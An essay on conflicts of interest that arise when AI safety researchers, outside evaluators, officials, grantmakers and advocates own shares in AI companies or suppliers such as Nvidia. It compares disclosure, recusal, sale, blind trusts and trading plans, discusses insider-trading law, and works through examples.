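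Avoiding shares doesn't make a researcher neutral. A safety charity may raise more money when people are frightened, and a researcher who has warned about extinction for ten years would find it embarrassing to be wrong. Short sellers of AI shares have a financial interest in bad news. Journalists and officials should be as alert to these interests as to a shareholder's, though they seldom involve as much money as early Anthropic employees hold in shares.

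The Anthropic employee who never noticed their shares thought that living in Berkeley or San Francisco influenced people's views of AI at least ten times as much as owning shares did. Salaries matter too. MIT's research policy (2017) adds up everything a researcher receives from one organisation, including pay, sponsored travel and shares. If an employee has a $400,000 salary and $50,000 of shares, giving up the shares would do little, but if the shares are worth $20 million, they are a bigger problem than the salary.

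Strict demands for independence could also drive capable people away. Carlsmith asked whether safety staff should come under pressure to refuse shares while their colleagues keep them. The engineer in the earlier example earns $400,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. A safety researcher on the same terms would lose 60 percent of their pay by refusing the shares. Some researchers who care about both safety and money would then choose to work on making AI more powerful. The company could avoid this by paying safety staff the full $1 million in cash, so the objection is more to the loss of pay than to independence.

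Few people outside the AI companies know enough to find a hidden flaw in an advanced model, and many of those who do have worked, lived or studied with people at the companies. A rule that excluded every evaluator with such ties might leave the testing to people who can't do it well. That is a good reason to tolerate an evaluator's friendships, but a much weaker reason to tolerate shares in the company whose models they test, because shares, unlike friendships, can be sold, and the evaluator would know just as much afterwards.

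## What researchers in different positions should disclose, avoid or sell

Suppose six people each own $60,000 of Nvidia shares. Each holding has the same small effect on Nvidia, but biased judgement would do far more damage in some of their jobs than in others.

| Position | Who relies on their judgement | What they can influence | Reasonable default for AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety employee | Managers, directors, readers of risk reports | Release dates and safeguards | Sell the employer's shares as they vest; buy no others |
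| Outside evaluator or auditor | The public, governments, the developer | Findings about a named company | Own none, including suppliers' shares |
| Government official | Everyone the rules protect or bind | Tests, standards and laws | Own none outside broad funds |
| Grantmaker | Donors and applicants | Which projects survive | Own none outside broad funds, or step aside |
| Public advocate | Voters, lawmakers, journalists | Opinion and votes | Disclose; sell if the shares become the story |
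| Academic without privileged access | Readers and students | What the field believes, slowly | Disclose in relevant papers |

### Safety staff inside a company

In 2024, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, described to TIME a tension that safety staff face all the time. Releasing the best model early gives a company a clear economic advantage, but more testing would make it more confident that the launch is safe. Employees who own shares profit from the early launch.

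Staff can also act together to pressure a company. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and employees with valuable shares campaigned for his return, and he was back within five days. The employees may have had other motives, such as loyalty, but a board with no duty to increase profits still faced pressure from people with a lot of money at stake.

No large AI developer appears to publish a rule against safety staff owning its shares. Anthropic is stricter with the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who own no shares in the company. This is odd, because the trustees supervise Anthropic from a distance, while its safety staff produce much of the evidence the trustees need.

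### Outside evaluators and auditors

Evaluators can affect several competitors at once. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and three-week attempts to find weaknesses in each company's system for monitoring its AI agents. An evaluator who owned shares in one of these companies while doing this work would have a conflict of interest when judging either.

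METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Its summary of this policy sets no limit on what staff can own. Apollo Research tests AI systems for deception. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. Apollo also refuses work if its pay depends on the result. But the published rule doesn't clearly cover an evaluator who owns Nvidia shares and tests a model that runs on Nvidia's chips.

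*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on auditors selling other services to those companies. It also describes AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but as signed it did not limit the assessors' investments.

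Financial auditors face a much stricter rule. Under American securities regulations, an accounting firm isn't independent if anyone on the audit team, or that person's spouse, owns even one share in the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that many AI experts own shares in AI companies, so excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. That is a good reason not to ban people who have ever owned such shares, but a weak reason not to make them sell before they start. The case against requiring a sale is strongest for former employees of unlisted companies, who may have no way to sell. Anthropic's listing removed that obstacle for most of its former staff.

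Selling shares doesn't make evaluators fully independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the higher two levels can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. An evaluator who owns no shares still has a reason to please Anthropic if they want to move up a level.

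### Government officials

American federal officials commit a crime if they work on a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of their spouse or minor children, unless an exemption or waiver applies. One exemption lets an official test a company's model if the household owns no more than $15,000 of the company's listed shares. The limit is $25,000 for a company that is affected by the test but isn't a party to the matter, such as a chip supplier. If the test could directly affect Nvidia, an official with $60,000 of Nvidia shares would therefore have to sell some, step aside or get a waiver. Diversified funds are exempt.

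The White House gave David Sacks a waiver in 2025 to work on AI policy while keeping some AI investments. Paul Christiano was more cautious about a different kind of tie, and resigned from Anthropic's trust before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff follow the general civil service rules. They must declare any shares, however small the holding, whose value they could increase through their work, including shares held by their immediate family. They must also follow instructions to keep, sell or manage those shares. Neither country's institute appears to publish stricter rules for AI shares. Stricter rules would be sensible, since a $15,000 stake in a developer can be a large part of a young official's savings.

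### Grantmakers

Coefficient Giving bans all staff from trading shares on a restricted list and from trading on important confidential information. Its policy on personal investments also covers bets on prediction markets, but exempts index funds. People who investigate grants must update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers then decide whether to tell the people who approve the grant about these, bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant.

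A ban on trading still lets researchers keep shares they already own. It could even stop a new employee from selling shares that create a conflict of interest, unless the lawyers make an exception.

Personal rules also can't fix an employer's dependence on AI wealth. Smith reports that Coefficient is likely to be one of the two main channels for new philanthropy funded mostly by the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated this new philanthropy at $370 billion. Applicants who want to criticise Anthropic should therefore be able to find out which donors will see their proposals.

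### Advocates and academics

No general rule requires public advocates to disclose their shares. The US House of Representatives makes outside witnesses disclose certain government grants and foreign payments, but not their investments. Advocates should still say which AI shares they own, roughly how much the shares are worth, and whether the policy they want would raise or lower the price. They should also avoid trading shortly before or after publishing anything that could move the price.

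Academics who use only public models and data are the least worrying case, because others can check their work. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* requires researchers to disclose certain interests so that MIT can decide whether they create a conflict or the appearance of one. Stanford's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* also aims to protect students and junior researchers, who may find it hard to object when a supervisor's investments influence their projects.

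Disclosure thresholds can be quite low. The *FCOI Policy* of Rendever, a virtual reality company, uses the definition in US rules for publicly funded health research. Under it, an investigator has a significant interest in a listed company if their shares in it and its payments to them over the past year total more than $5,000 and seem related to their work. At the price on 4 December 2026, 40 Anthropic shares would exceed that amount. Privately funded AI safety research may fall outside such rules, but $5,000 is a sensible threshold for it too.

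An academic who accepts early access to a model needs to follow the rules for evaluators instead, because the company can withdraw the access and the academic may learn things that restrict their trading.

### Insider trading

Insider trading law lets people own shares but limits when they can trade them. In the United States, it is illegal to trade on material non-public information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and the size of its likely effect. For example, if an incident report suggests a 20 percent chance of a delay that would cut the share price by 20 percent, the expected fall is 4 percent. The report would probably be material, though there is no fixed percentage threshold.

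In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that people outside a company also commit fraud if they secretly trade on information entrusted to them. A confidentiality agreement normally creates the duty this rule requires. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for matters such as access to unreleased models and relationships with AI companies. Even knowing that a test has begun might help an investor guess a model's release date.

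Confidential information about one company can also bear on the value of another. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek made investors doubt how many chips AI would need. Anyone who had tested a similar model in confidence before its release would have had important information about Nvidia's value. A serious safety failure at OpenAI could raise the value of Anthropic and lower that of OpenAI's suppliers.

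The law on trading in related companies is less settled. In 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an employee of the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes, he bought options on Incyte, a similar company whose shares rose when the news came out. A California jury found him liable for insider trading in 2024. The case relied partly on Medivation's policy, which forbade employees from using its secrets to trade in other listed companies. Evaluators who have signed a similar policy should assume that it covers Nvidia.

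Someone who keeps their shares because of confidential good news doesn't break insider trading law, because they make no trade. The law can even prolong a conflict of interest, because an evaluator who discovers a serious flaw generally can't sell until the information is public, and so has to finish the report while owning the shares. Evaluators therefore need to sell before they get access to confidential information.

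Pre-arranged trading plans can help people who regularly learn secrets. In the United States, a person can set up a plan when they know nothing material that the public doesn't. The plan fixes the number of shares, the prices and the dates, or a formula for them. A broker makes the trades after a waiting period of 30 days for most people and at least 90 for directors and senior officers. The trades can go ahead even if the person has learned something important in the meantime. Changing the amounts, prices or dates counts as setting up a new plan and restarts the wait.

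The weakness of planned sales is that an employee who learns good news can cancel one without making an illegal trade, though cancelling may cast doubt on whether the employee made the plan honestly. An employer can prevent this by requiring its approval for any cancellation.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lets others allow for the conflict | The conflict remains |
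| Recusal | Keeps the owner out of a decision | The decision loses their expertise |
| Diversified funds | Make each company a small part of the owner's wealth | The owner still gains from an AI boom |
| Blind trust | Hides a manager's trades from the owner | The owner knows what went in |
| Donor-advised fund or foundation | Removes most personal gain | The owner may still want more to give away |
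| Dated commitment to sell | Limits how long the conflict lasts | The price matters until that date |
| Full sale | Ends the financial interest | Tax, lost gains, sometimes no buyer |

Disclosing a conflict of interest can harm the people it is meant to protect. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because rejecting it could look like an accusation. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Holden Karnofsky's habit of opening meetings by mentioning his wife's position at Anthropic was honest, but a written notice from his employer beforehand might have worked better.

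Disclosure is more useful when people can still avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often chose not to have them. Employers should therefore ask about shares before assigning a project, not when the report is ready to publish.

Recusal works well for an occasional conflict. METR lists 25 technical staff, so if five of them owned Anthropic shares and stepped aside, it would have a fifth fewer of them for every Anthropic review. A researcher with a large holding in Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry, might have to step aside from nearly everything.

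Blind trusts suit rich officials better than researchers. Someone who puts $5 million of Anthropic shares into a blind trust knows that the trust holds them until the manager sells them. American ethics rules therefore treat the original assets as a conflict until the manager reports having sold them. A researcher with $60,000 would do better to buy an index fund than to pay a manager and lawyers.

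Giving shares to a donor-advised fund removes most of the conflict of interest if the fund sells them and puts the money into a broad index fund. Many funds sell donated shares promptly. If the donor arranges for the fund to keep the shares, the amount the donor can give away still depends on the share price, as with Dustin Moskovitz's foundation.

A promise to sell by a certain date can tempt a researcher to delay bad findings until after the sale. An evaluator who plans to sell in June gains if a damaging report is held until July. Selling in equal monthly instalments reduces the gain from any one delay, but selling before the work begins is simpler.

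Beth Barnes, METR's founder, sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally. It also wouldn't let her donate the shares, put them in a donor-advised fund or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of any OpenAI equity, which greatly reduced what she personally stood to gain while she waited to sell.

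Her experience also shows why shares shouldn't be the only concern. Barnes thinks the biggest obstacles to criticising AI companies are confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Criticising a company can make it less willing to collaborate, even if the critic owns none of its shares.

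### An evaluator with Nvidia shares

Suppose an evaluator who is about to test an unreleased Anthropic model owns Nvidia shares bought for $10,000 and now worth $60,000. Nvidia supplies chips to the AI industry and bought Anthropic shares at the listing, so the findings could affect Nvidia's share price in two ways.

They should tell their employer now and sell before they get access to the model. At a 15 percent tax rate they would owe $7,500, much of which they would probably have had to pay eventually. If they then put the remaining $52,500 in an index fund with 7 percent in Nvidia, their Nvidia stake would fall to about $3,700. A finding that cut Nvidia's price by 5 percent would cost them about $180 through that stake instead of $3,000.

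If Nvidia beats the index fund by 10 percentage points over the next year, the sale will cost the evaluator about $5,250. That is a small sum to give up for a report that nobody can dismiss by pointing to the author's shares. An evaluator who already planned to donate the money could give the shares directly to a charity, and in the United States this would usually avoid the capital gains tax.

If the evaluator has already tested unreleased models, they should ask a lawyer before selling. They may have to move to work that doesn't affect Nvidia until the important information is public. Setting up a trading plan while they have that information wouldn't protect them.

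### A company researcher with unvested shares

Suppose a researcher runs safety tests at a listed AI company that has promised them $800,000 of its shares, a quarter of which vest each year. They can't sell the shares before they vest, and many companies forbid staff from offsetting the risk by betting against the share price.

The researcher should set up a plan that sells each instalment of shares as soon as it vests. American employees usually owe income tax on such shares when they vest, so selling immediately adds little or no tax. But most of the conflict of interest remains early on, because most of the shares have not yet vested. If the share price stays flat for a year and then falls by 20 percent, the researcher loses $120,000 on the unvested shares, compared with $160,000 if they had also kept the first instalment.

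The company could solve more of the problem by replacing the unvested shares with fixed cash payments on the same dates. The researcher would then lose nothing if a finding lowered the share price, though they could still lose future payments if the company dismissed them. To address that, the company could promise to pay the full amount to anyone it dismisses after they raise a safety concern. If the researcher refused the shares instead, their value would go to the other shareholders.

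If the company won't change how it pays the researcher, it can rely less on the researcher's judgement. The testers can write down before each test what result would delay a release, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. Someone without shares, such as an outside evaluator, can make the final recommendation, and the researcher can send the raw results directly to the trustees or independent directors. The company should disclose in its published risk report that the people who ran the tests own shares.
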